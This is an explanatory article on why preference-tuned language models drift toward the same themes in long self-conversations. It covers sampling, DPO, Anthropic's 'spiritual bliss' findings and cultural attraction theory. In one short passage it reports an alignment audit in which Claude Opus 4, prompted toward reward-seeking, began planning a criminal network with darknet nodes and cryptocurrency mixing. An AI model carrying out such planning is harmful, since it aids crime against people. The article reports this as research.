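# Why preference-tuned language models converge on a few themes over long conversations

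## Background: how chat models are tuned and what happens in a conversation

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models whose developers trained them further, first on examples of good answers and then on judgments about which of two answers is better. This second step is called preference tuning, and the judgments can come from people or from another AI. Preference-tuned models often return to a few themes and moods in long conversations. The tendency is clearest when two copies of one model talk to each other. For example, copies of Anthropic's Claude moved from open-ended beginnings to gratitude and spiritual reflection. Whether preference tuning causes this depends partly on how a model produces text in a conversation and on what the tuning rewards.

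### Generating text

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls this loop autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the sequence reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so an unusual word early in a reply shifts the odds for all the words that follow.

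Developers can adjust how random the draw is by dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. This has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them so they sum to one. Suppose a model gives one token 90% and another 10% at T = 1. At T = 0.5, both probabilities are squared and rescaled, and the split becomes roughly 99 to 1. At T = 2, it becomes 75 to 25. Raising a distribution's probabilities to any power above one and rescaling them is called sharpening, so any temperature below one sharpens the distribution.

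Entropy measures this spread in bits. For options with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p. A 50/50 choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 choice has about 0.47 bits, the 99/1 choice that sharpening produced has about 0.1 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Raising the temperature can make a model less repetitive, but only within limits, because temperature acts on each token separately and makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a preference-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At a temperature of 1.4, one story broke down halfway into stray names and scraps of code. Some commercial models no longer have this control. Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature a developer sets, according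 to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### What the model receives at each turn

The model has no separate memory of a conversation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, formatting code that joins all the messages so far into a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message begins and whether it came from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. When the user replies, the template formats the whole conversation again, including the model's last answer, and the model continues from this longer sequence.

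By default, developers who build on these models must send the full history with every request, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. OpenAI will store the history for a customer, but it still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input at every turn. The model's parameters also stay fixed while it generates text, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out. The model is therefore the same at turn 40 as at turn 1, and any change in its behavior, apart from random sampling, must come from the text it has received.

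In an ordinary chat, much of the text in the model's context is its own, because its answers accumulate there and are often longer than the user's questions. In self-conversation, two copies of one model talk with no human input after the opening prompt, and the experimenter passes each copy's output to the other as if a user had written it. The model therefore writes everything in the context except that prompt and any system instructions. Anthropic notes that earlier assistant messages do not have to come from Claude, so a researcher can rewrite any part of the history and watch what the model does next.

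A very long conversation can exceed the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts this limit at a million tokens for the company's current models. Newer Claude models keep the reasoning they write before answering in the context, while older ones discard it after the turn. Chat interfaces may drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. They can also use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary that Claude writes. Because the model generates the summary, its habits in choosing what to include could still influence the conversation after the original wording is gone.

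### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the main pretraining run covered 6 trillion tokens. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, when Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

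Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the question-and-answer format by training it to imitate example answers, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Developers usually leave the user's messages out of the loss, so the model practises writing replies rather than questions. This kind of training does little to prepare the model for self-conversation, in which each copy has to treat another assistant's replies as a user's messages.

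In preference tuning, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Lambert considers this stage largely about style and credits it with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that users now expect. This stage would be the first place to look for the origin of a recurring mood.

The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. With verifiable rewards, a program assigns the scores, so they don't depend on anyone's taste. For example, if the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a final answer of 77 scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. For code, the program runs a set of tests.

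Three published recipes show how the balance between the stages has changed. The figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and for Tülu 3 are Lambert's. Those for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, come from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
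| SFT | about 10,000 examples | about 1 million examples | about 2.3 million examples |
| Preference tuning | comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 | about 1 million pairs | about 200,000 pairs |
| Verifiable rewards | none | about 10,000 prompts | about 105,000 prompts |

The order of the training stages is not fixed. The last stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences, and several 2026 models combine the skills of separately trained specialist models in a final round. A difference between a base model and a finished chat model may therefore come from any of these stages. Researchers need the intermediate versions to attribute it to preference tuning, but few developers publish them. Olmo 3 is valuable because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage.

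### The reward model and the tuning objective

Comparisons alone cannot score a new answer. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each answer as having a hidden strength that observed choices reflect imperfectly. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

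P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(gap) over the recorded comparisons, with the gap taken as the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This pushes preferred answers up and rejected ones down. Even a mild taste leaves a mark: if raters pick the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting model gives warmth a bonus of about 0.4.

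The language model then trains against these scores under a restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and y an answer it generates to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is the model as it was before preference tuning, normally the SFT version. E stands for the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model:

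KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the tuned model splits 90/10, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. It penalizes dropping an answer much less than adding a new one, which matters for variety. If the tuned model drops one of the two answers completely, the divergence is only 1 bit, but it is infinite if the tuned model gives any probability to an answer that the reference model would never give.

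Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the model among answers that the reward model can score accurately, and it preserves variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. How well it preserves variety depends on its coefficient, β, which Slocum and colleagues report is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward score, so values that small turn slight differences in score into large differences in probability. Slocum and colleagues also separate the penalty into two parts, one that favours high entropy and one that favours answers that are likely under the reference model, with a single β setting the strength of both.

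Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It uses β times the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's as the reward, and fits that reward directly to the comparisons. The verifiable-reward stage of Olmo 3's training, however, has no KL penalty.

The standard objective also leaves out the rest of the conversation. Lambert explains that in the usual setup, one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, and the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. The prompt may contain earlier turns, and developers can model longer exchanges, but training ordinarily does not score the state of a conversation after 40 turns. If tuned models still converge on the same few themes, the more likely explanation is a small preference at each turn that accumulates, since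 training did not reward where the conversation ended up.

### Mode collapse, thematic drift and convergence

Three different observations can all prompt the complaint that a model "always says the same thing".

Mode collapse is a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt. For example, a model asked for a bakery name in 100 fresh conversations might answer "The Golden Crust" 85 times. In a similar real case, the DPO model that Slocum and colleagues tested kept naming its fictional doctor Amelia. Researchers can detect mode collapse without a long conversation by sampling several answers to the same prompt, as Karouzos and colleagues did when they drew 16 answers to each prompt.

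Thematic drift happens over the course of one conversation, so a single transcript is enough to observe it. For example, a user might ask how to adjust the gears on a bicycle, and the conversation might move to why people repair old things by turn 20 and to impermanence by turn 40. Drift doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong with the model, since conversations between people wander too.

Conversations converge when they start on different topics and end on the same few themes. For example, an experimenter might start 50 conversations on topics such as bicycle gears, tax law and chess openings, and find that by turn 40 about 45 of them have become exchanges of thanks and remarks on the joy of curiosity. A reader who saw only the end of one of these conversations could not tell what topic it started on.

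Neither drift nor mode collapse implies convergence. The bicycle conversation might drift to Belgian history and the chess conversation to medieval Persia, and all 50 could end on different topics. A model with mode collapse might give the same bakery name and the same summary of tax law nearly every time, but the bakery and tax conversations would be no closer in topic.

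## What models converge on when they talk to each other

Most of the evidence on convergence comes from self-conversation. Anthropic's figures for its Claude models are the most detailed. A smaller survey covers models from several other developers, and one experiment used base models. The experimenters chose different opening prompts and judged the endings differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

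### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described the pattern in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them no task, only a minimal opening such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want".

The conversations usually went through the same phases. The copies greeted each other and remarked on how interesting it was to meet another AI. In 90–100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic writing. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages. The copies drew their spiritual language from Buddhism and other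 Eastern traditions and almost never mentioned supernatural beings. In one sample transcript, they exchange "Namaste" and then send bracketed notes such as "Silence" and "Perfect stillness".

The mood varied even less than the topic. Anthropic described the conversations as universally enthusiastic, collaborative, curious, contemplative and warm, including when the copies wrote stories together or discussed how AIs communicate.

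Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, an average of about 96 times, or about three times a turn. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of the conversations and "dance" in 99%. Some of the other top words, such as "every", "always" and "feel", could appear in any long conversation, and there is no baseline from Claude's conversations on other subjects. "Dance" and "eternal" are better evidence because a 30-turn conversation about tax law, for example, could easily include neither.

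Emoji use varied more. The most common emoji, a dizzy-star symbol, appeared in 65.5% of the conversations, and folded hands appeared in 42.5%. The spiral emoji's average of 15 uses per conversation is misleading, because a single conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total for all 200. The pages of spirals that made these conversations memorable were therefore unusual, unlike the talk of consciousness.

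In another version of the experiment, either copy could end the conversation at any time, and the conversations lasted only about seven turns. The copies still discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but they typically ended the conversation before any spiritual phase began. The later phases therefore occur partly because the experimenter keeps the conversation going.

Anthropic saw the same ending in conversations that did have a task. In automated alignment tests, an auditor gave Opus 4 a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. In one, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking behavior. Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing, and ended with the characters for "one", "nothing" and "emptiness" and a line about a gateless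 gate.

The 13% is probably the most informative number in the card, because these conversations began on widely different subjects, none of them close to philosophy. Still, about seven in eight of the audits did not end this way, and the overall figure doesn't show which tasks most often did or how much the auditor's own messages contributed.

Anthropic named this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is, roughly, a state that a process reaches from many starting points. The company reported that it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way, that other Claude models did it too, and that it had observed no comparable state.

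### Later Claude models

Within a year Anthropic had found several others. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic had each of several Claude models hold 200 conversations with itself. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and opened with some variant of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The researchers classified each conversation by its main topic and how it ended.

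Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and the most common topic for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It was dominant in fewer than 5% of conversations for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The table shows how topic and ending changed together across three of the models.

| Model | Most common topic | A frequent end state |
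|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | consciousness | "spiritual bliss", 32% of conversations |
| Opus 4.6 | how far the exchange is a performance, 46% | exchanges of single emoji, 57% |
| Mythos Preview | uncertainty about its own experience, 50% | coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish, 55% |

The drop from 72% to under 5% probably overstates how much the subject changed. In a sample opening, Opus 4 asks the other copy what kind of consciousness or experience it has. In another, Mythos Preview asks what the other copy's experience is like right now, and asks for an unrehearsed answer. The newer model dwells on doubt, but both conversations begin with one AI asking another what it is like to be an AI, and a coarser classification would put them under the same theme.

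The endings changed more clearly. Anthropic defined the bliss ending as long runs of affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and found none in models from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 ended in single-emoji exchanges in 66% of its conversations, even more often than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2. Older models often used stars and infinity signs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used waving hands and thumbs-up signs, and Mythos Preview often used seedlings, ocean waves and handshakes.

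One Mythos Preview transcript shows how a conversation can stay coherent and still get stuck. The two copies of the model begin by discussing whether their uncertainty about their own experience is genuine or performed. They then write a sonnet together about a function that calls itself, and try to say goodbye. One copy promises not to answer any further symbols and the other thanks it and declares the exchange over, but the next message is a turtle emoji and the goodbyes continue.

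Anthropic found that all the models lacked direction when nobody gave them an objective. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but their conversations lost that structure within a few turns. The researchers were unsure whether the differences between models are personalities in any meaningful sense or just stylistic habits from training.

In a related test, a user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. As in self-conversation, the model wrote nearly everything in its own context. For about seven turns it expressed confusion and remarked on the pattern. Then it settled on a format, such as a serial story or a newsletter, and built it up over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi" of its own. The stories were all different. In one, 11 animals from "Hi-topia" set out to confront a villain named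 "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". But the conversations followed a fairly consistent arc, and many of the stories touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard.

Anthropic has released several models since then, but its more recent cards give the subject less prominence. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 has no heading for open-ended self-conversations in its table of contents, and neither does its July card for Claude Opus 5 or its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card for Claude Fable 5.2, has no such heading either, though it concentrates on what is new. The April figures describe older models, and the current ones may well end their conversations differently.

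### Models from other developers

In an informal survey in February 2026, a researcher ran the same kind of experiment on models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and others. The researcher gave each model the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and let two copies of it talk for 30 turns, starting from one of five open-ended prompts, such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" Each model behaved roughly the same way across the five prompts, but the models differed greatly from one another.

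When copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 talked to each other, they typically started with a big question, turned it into a governance framework and then refined the procedures indefinitely, without discussing any philosophy. In one conversation, they drafted version after version of a "Growth Contract", a plan for someone's career. To continue, they needed to know the person's job. Each copy asked the other for its job, apparently treating it as the user, but neither had one. Eventually one answered "engineering", and they resumed planning.

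Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, ended in what the researcher called word salad. Another model started with concrete topics, moved into a mixture of technical and spiritual language, and repeated two parting phrases for its last dozen or so turns. A third spent 30–50% of its turns saying goodbye. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than most. In one conversation, its copies questioned whether their modest self-descriptions were honest, agreed that they had reached a natural end, and exchanged several blank messages until one pointed out that the silence had become a loop too. The released Olmo models had no consistent theme, though some of their conversations ended in repeated farewells.

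Five conversations per model, read by one person, are much weaker evidence than Anthropic's 200. They are too few to establish a precise rate or a subtle difference between two models. But the contrast between GPT-5.2's procedures and Claude Opus 4's spiritual verse is clear, and it does not depend on how a rater separates similar topics.

A model's subject and style can also depend on its conversation partner. When someone repeated the survey's setup with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the copies produced long, orderly plans for "stakeholder engagement" in one sector after another. The same person connected GPT-4o to a persona called Fi, which wrote in a mystical style about stillness and sanctuary. GPT-4o replied in the same style, although it had no persona instructions of its own.

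Pairs of different models gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a color called "synchroil" to stand for mutual recognition between AIs, wrote a five-clause covenant in its honor, and performed a "rite of encoding". Sonnet then wrote that the two were only iterating on their own outputs and that ending the exchange might be better. Grok agreed, but they still finished by sending the same few symbols back and forth, along with the sentence "Synchroil rests."

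### Themes, verbatim loops and farewells

Researchers use "attractor" and "convergence" for several outcomes that may have different causes. One is verbatim repetition. In one run of the February survey, the opening prompt asked copies of GPT-5.2 to talk about rock climbing. They began with questions about bouldering and training, moved on to why gyms grade routes differently, and then drafted a short reply for someone caught in an argument about it. They polished the reply until they were just repeating "Grades are local" to each other, still on the original topic.

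Base models, which have had no preference tuning, also fall into this kind of repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B. They used 50 opening sentences, ten each from novels, news articles, scientific papers, Wikipedia and text written by GPT-4o. Each model continued the other's latest message for 25 turns of two messages each. In 35 of the 50 runs, the models fell into a repetitive loop before the end. One run began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved to coffee shops and ended in a list of places the writer liked to go, such as the local grocery store, the local pharmacy and the local post office. Once a loop had started, it usually lasted until the final turn.

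Several features of the experiment made loops more likely. Maiti and colleagues limited each message to 50 tokens and showed each model only the message before its own, so its input couldn't reveal that a passage had already appeared several times. They also used a temperature of 0.7, which favors the most likely continuations. The 70% rate therefore can't be applied to chat models, which see the whole conversation. The study does show that a loop alone is poor evidence about preference tuning. The loops also didn't share a subject, and some of the runs that escaped repetition drifted far from their opening sentence, in a few cases to code or lists of numbers.

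Repetition and theme can also vary independently among chat models. One reader of the February survey ran each model's transcripts through a file compressor, which stores a repeated passage only once, so repetitive text shrinks more. The transcripts of Trinity Large, a model from Arcee AI, shrank by a factor of 57, and those of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by a factor of 34. For both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the factor was about 11. This measure is crude because it also counts phrases that recur across separate conversations, but it suggests that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 repeated themselves about equally, even though they talked about very different things.

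Farewell loops are probably caused more by the experiment's setup than by the model. Each copy has to answer every message, so a goodbye gets a goodbye in return, and since neither copy has anything to add, the messages shrink to a heart, a wave or a blank. Opus 4's early exits support this explanation, because its copies left cleanly when they could. Mythos Preview's conversations most often end with the copies discussing their inability to leave, which also supports it, because they are describing their situation correctly.

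The shared themes and moods are harder to explain as by-products of the setup. Having to keep replying can explain why two copies of Opus 4 went on thanking each other, but not why they turned to cosmic unity while copies of GPT-5.2 turned to version numbers. If preference tuning has a distinctive effect on long conversations, researchers should look for it in these themes and moods.

### Do open-ended prompts invite these themes?

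A skeptic could answer that the prompts supply the themes. When an experimenter tells an AI that it is free, gives it nothing to do and connects it to another AI, the obvious topic is what they are. On this view, 200 conversations about consciousness all respond to essentially the same prompt, and their agreement is closer to mode collapse than to convergence.

The transcripts partly support this objection. In the sample openings from both Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, the very first message asks about inner experience, so those conversations didn't have to drift there. Strictly speaking, convergence also requires conversations that start on different topics, and variants of "explore freely" are nearly the same starting point. The objection is weaker for what came later in the conversations. An invitation to explore does not mention gratitude or Sanskrit, and when Opus 4 could stop early, it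 usually stopped before reaching the spiritual phase.

The prompts also can't account for the differences between models. GPT-5.2 received the same kind of invitation but wrote procedures. One set of prompts produced celebratory affirmations from Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and single emoji from its Opus 4.6.

Conversations that begin with a specific task or role are the better test, but there are few of them, and Opus 4's 13% is the only substantial figure. The February researcher also built a small imitation of Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another, using some of the site's prompts and data. After about 20 turns, the Claude agents were writing about consciousness and a cosmos learning to know itself. But consciousness was already among the most popular subjects on the real Moltbook, so the borrowed material may have led the agents to it.

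In another variation, one copy played a human user who was bored at work. Grok's copies started with spreadsheets and moved on to fantasy football, a difficult video game and beer, writing in increasingly frantic capital letters. Claude's copies mostly tried to end the conversation. The one playing the human pretended to close a laptop, and the two exchanged hearts. The new role changed the topics, but Grok's copies still escalated and Claude's still took a long time to say goodbye.

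The most direct test was a system prompt that prohibited GPT-5.2's usual frameworks, protocols, version numbers, code, decision trees and heavy formatting, and required it to talk as a person would. With an open-ended first message, the conversation began fairly naturally, with remarks on being busy but unsatisfied. The two copies avoided the vocabulary of systems but still ended up building one. By turn 22, one copy was asking the other to choose from two lists of keywords so that it could assign a ten-minute task based on the answer. The final message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph, including a list of forbidden words.

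The researcher then combined the same prohibitions with an instruction to talk about climbing, and ran the conversation three times with similar results. The copies stayed on climbing and avoided the "Grades are local" loop. They discussed how a twist of the hips can make it easier to clip the rope, and by the late turns they were tracing how one small slip leads to the next until the climber falls. The ban and a concrete subject were together enough to keep the conversation on topic, but GPT-5.2 still broke everything down into causes and corrections.

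## Attractors and cultural attraction theory

Anthropic called Claude's spiritual endings an "attractor state", a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Anthropologists had already borrowed it to explain why folktales and customs last. The mathematical meaning is stricter, but the anthropological one better describes what happens when a text passes repeatedly through a language model.

### Attractors in dynamical systems

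A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that turns the current state into the next one. An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from a wide range of starting points and stays close to after a small disturbance. For example, a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and rolls back if someone nudges it. A marble can also balance on top of an upturned bowl, but the top is not an attractor because a nudge sends the marble away for good. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction.

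Some attractors are single states, called fixed points. Others are limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same sequence of states. Language models can fall into such cycles when they paraphrase their own paraphrases. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models do this for 15 rounds, starting from English sentences written by people. The models mostly alternated between two wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in one round, a "protection" in the next, and then a "safeguard" again.

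The two-step cycles also persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four paraphrasing prompts and, in another test, when they alternated among four models. But their procedure favored repetition, because in each round they passed on only the most probable of ten candidates.

These cycles are attractors, but they do not make different topics converge. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so repeatedly paraphrasing a sentence about the filibuster leads to two alternating sentences about the filibuster, and starting with a sentence about gardening would lead to two about gardening. Each attractor therefore has a small basin. Conversations converge on a theme only if many different openings lie in the same basin.

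Chat models also generate text partly at random, so the same conversation can continue in different ways. For such a process, it is better to think of an attractor as a region that the process reaches from many starting points and tends to return to when disturbed. The evidence from self-conversation mostly concerns the first property. To test the second, a researcher could interrupt a settled conversation, for example with a question about tax law, and see whether it returns to its earlier themes.

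### Why culture is stable

People who retell *Cinderella* almost never repeat it word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother are still there. If their changes were random, errors would accumulate until the story was unrecognizable. According to cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed, listeners rebuild a story from what they heard and what they already know, and they tend to rebuild it in similar ways. Culture can therefore be stable even when nobody copies it faithfully.

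Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student taking notes at a lecture. If the lecturer misspells a word, the student writes it correctly, as most other students would. Faithful copying would have preserved the mistake. The paper's other example is the word "red". A child hears it applied to many shades but settles on a typical red that human color vision makes especially noticeable. Other children have similar vision, so they settle on nearly the same shade.

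Attraction theorists have not always meant the same thing by an attractor. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found four meanings in their work:

- a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive
- a point around which variants cluster
- a variant that becomes more common over time
- an equilibrium at which the mix of variants settles.

Buskell uses Claidière and Sperber's model of smoking to show that a population can cluster around a different value from the ones individuals tend to adjust toward. People in the model smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day. Each newcomer picks an older person to learn from and then adjusts the habit, most often toward 5 or 25 a day. If newcomers pick at random, the population clusters around 5 and 25. If they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke 10 a day, it clusters around 10, even though they still adjust what they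 learn in the same way.

The same ambiguity affects claims about chatbots. "Gratitude is an attractor for Claude" could mean that each reply tends to be slightly more thankful than the message before it. It could also mean that conversations end in thanks, which might happen without gradual build-up if the copies started thanking each other only when they ran out of things to discuss.

### The dispute over selection

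Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich model culture with tools from population genetics and put more weight on selection. In their approach, people choose among existing variants and copy one fairly faithfully, as parents do when they name a baby. Henrich and Boyd also built a model in which selection alone determines the outcome, however strong the attraction is.

*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) illustrates this model with beliefs about the moon. Some people think the moon acts on purpose, others think it is a big rock, and mixed beliefs tend to drift toward one of these extremes. If people have even a slight preference for learning from those who think the moon is a rock, everyone eventually thinks so.

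Claidière and Sperber objected that this result depends on assuming that the favored belief lies exactly at one of the attractors and that everyone near an attractor is certain to move toward it. If people instead preferred to learn from those with a mixed belief, the population would still end up at one of the extremes, and attraction would help decide which. If people could also escape an attractor by chance, the outcome would depend on the relative strength of attraction and selection.

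Claidière and colleagues later argued that selection is a special case of attraction. They illustrated attraction without a selective advantage using two pronunciations of "data" and invented numbers. "Dar-ta" and "day-ta" reproduce themselves equally well, but people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", which fits English better, and the reverse is rare. "Day-ta" starts at 0.1% of utterances and settles at 86% after 40 steps.

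Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that if "attraction" covers every directional change, it is another name for cultural evolution. They prefer a narrow sense that covers only the changes people make to what they receive. They also point out that whether transmission preserves or reconstructs depends on the unit of analysis. Retellings of *Cinderella* preserve the plot but reconstruct the sentences. Attraction theorists still see a real disagreement. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, defends the claim that culture spreads mainly through mechanisms such as argument and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful copying.

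Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one experiment that had compared the two processes directly. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had participants pass on stories containing disgusting details. In one version, each person retold the story from memory. In another, people could only choose whether to read a story and pass it on unchanged. Disgusting material did better in both versions, but selection seemed to have the larger effect, because the less disgusting material disappeared completely only when people chose what to pass on.

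The narrow sense of attraction suits self-conversation well. Selection happens earlier, during preference tuning, when raters choose between answers. Once the conversation starts, each copy receives one message and writes one reply, and nobody chooses among alternative replies. Any movement toward a theme must therefore come from how the model transforms what it receives.

### Naming an attractor and explaining it

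An attractor describes a pattern without explaining it, so it is circular to say that Claude writes about cosmic unity because of a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Sperber made the same point about culture in 1996, writing that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything" (quoted in Buskell). A cultural attractor describes a pattern in how people change what they receive. The explanation has to come from whatever biases those changes, which attraction theorists call factors of attraction.

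Buskell sorts these factors into three groups. Reconstructive learning covers the knowledge, feelings and expectations that people use to rebuild what they learn. Motivational factors affect which behavior people choose, as when China's Qing dynasty made men wear the Manchu haircut on pain of death. Ecological factors come from people's surroundings, such as a lack of clay for making pots.

Self-conversation probably involves similar factors. The habits a model learned in training resemble the knowledge people use to rebuild a story. The rule that each copy must answer every message, which leads to the farewell loops, is part of the model's environment. If the themes come from training, calling them attractors does not show which stage of training is responsible.

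### Transmission chains

The standard experiment on attraction is the transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game in which each participant receives a text or drawing from the previous one and passes on a new version. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) credits the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change through repeated reproduction. Bartlett published his book on the subject in 1932. In a later experiment by Alex Mesoudi and Andrew Whiten, people passed on descriptions of everyday events. They replaced details such as opening a door and taking a seat with statements that someone went to a restaurant, a description that did not appear in the original text.

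Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, were among the first to replace the human participants in such experiments with a language model. They used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and stories from five earlier human studies. The model summarized a story, then its own summary, and then that second summary. They ran five such chains in each experiment.

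ChatGPT favored the same kinds of information as people had. It kept more negative details than positive ones and more social information than nonsocial information. The gap was largest for threats. The model kept warnings that a product might cause injury much more often than neutral statements about it. Its summaries also mostly resolved ambiguous details negatively, such as whether a man who takes an old woman's bag in one story is helping her or stealing it.

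Most of the change happened in the first summary, and later versions were broadly stable. Acerbi and Stubbersfield acknowledge that one summary was enough to reveal the biases. The study gives little evidence that small biases build up over many steps. The prompt also asked for a shorter story, so the model could do little except leave information out. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024) treats preferences for certain content as a form of selection, which is reasonable if each detail counts as a separate unit.

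Longer chains give a different result. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass messages along chains of 100 steps, with 100 chains for each condition, and told it at each step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A news article began with 26 facts and other details and ended with about nine, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. This part of the study used only one article, so it shows the text becoming stable but cannot show whether different texts converge.

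Other parts used texts that differed in certainty or emotional intensity, and these did converge, on moderate confidence and muted emotion. That is nearly the opposite of Claude's ecstatic endings. The instruction probably explains some of the difference, because asking for the important parts tends to produce a dry summary. So the mood a chain settles into is not evidence of a fixed trait of language models in general.

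### The telephone-game study

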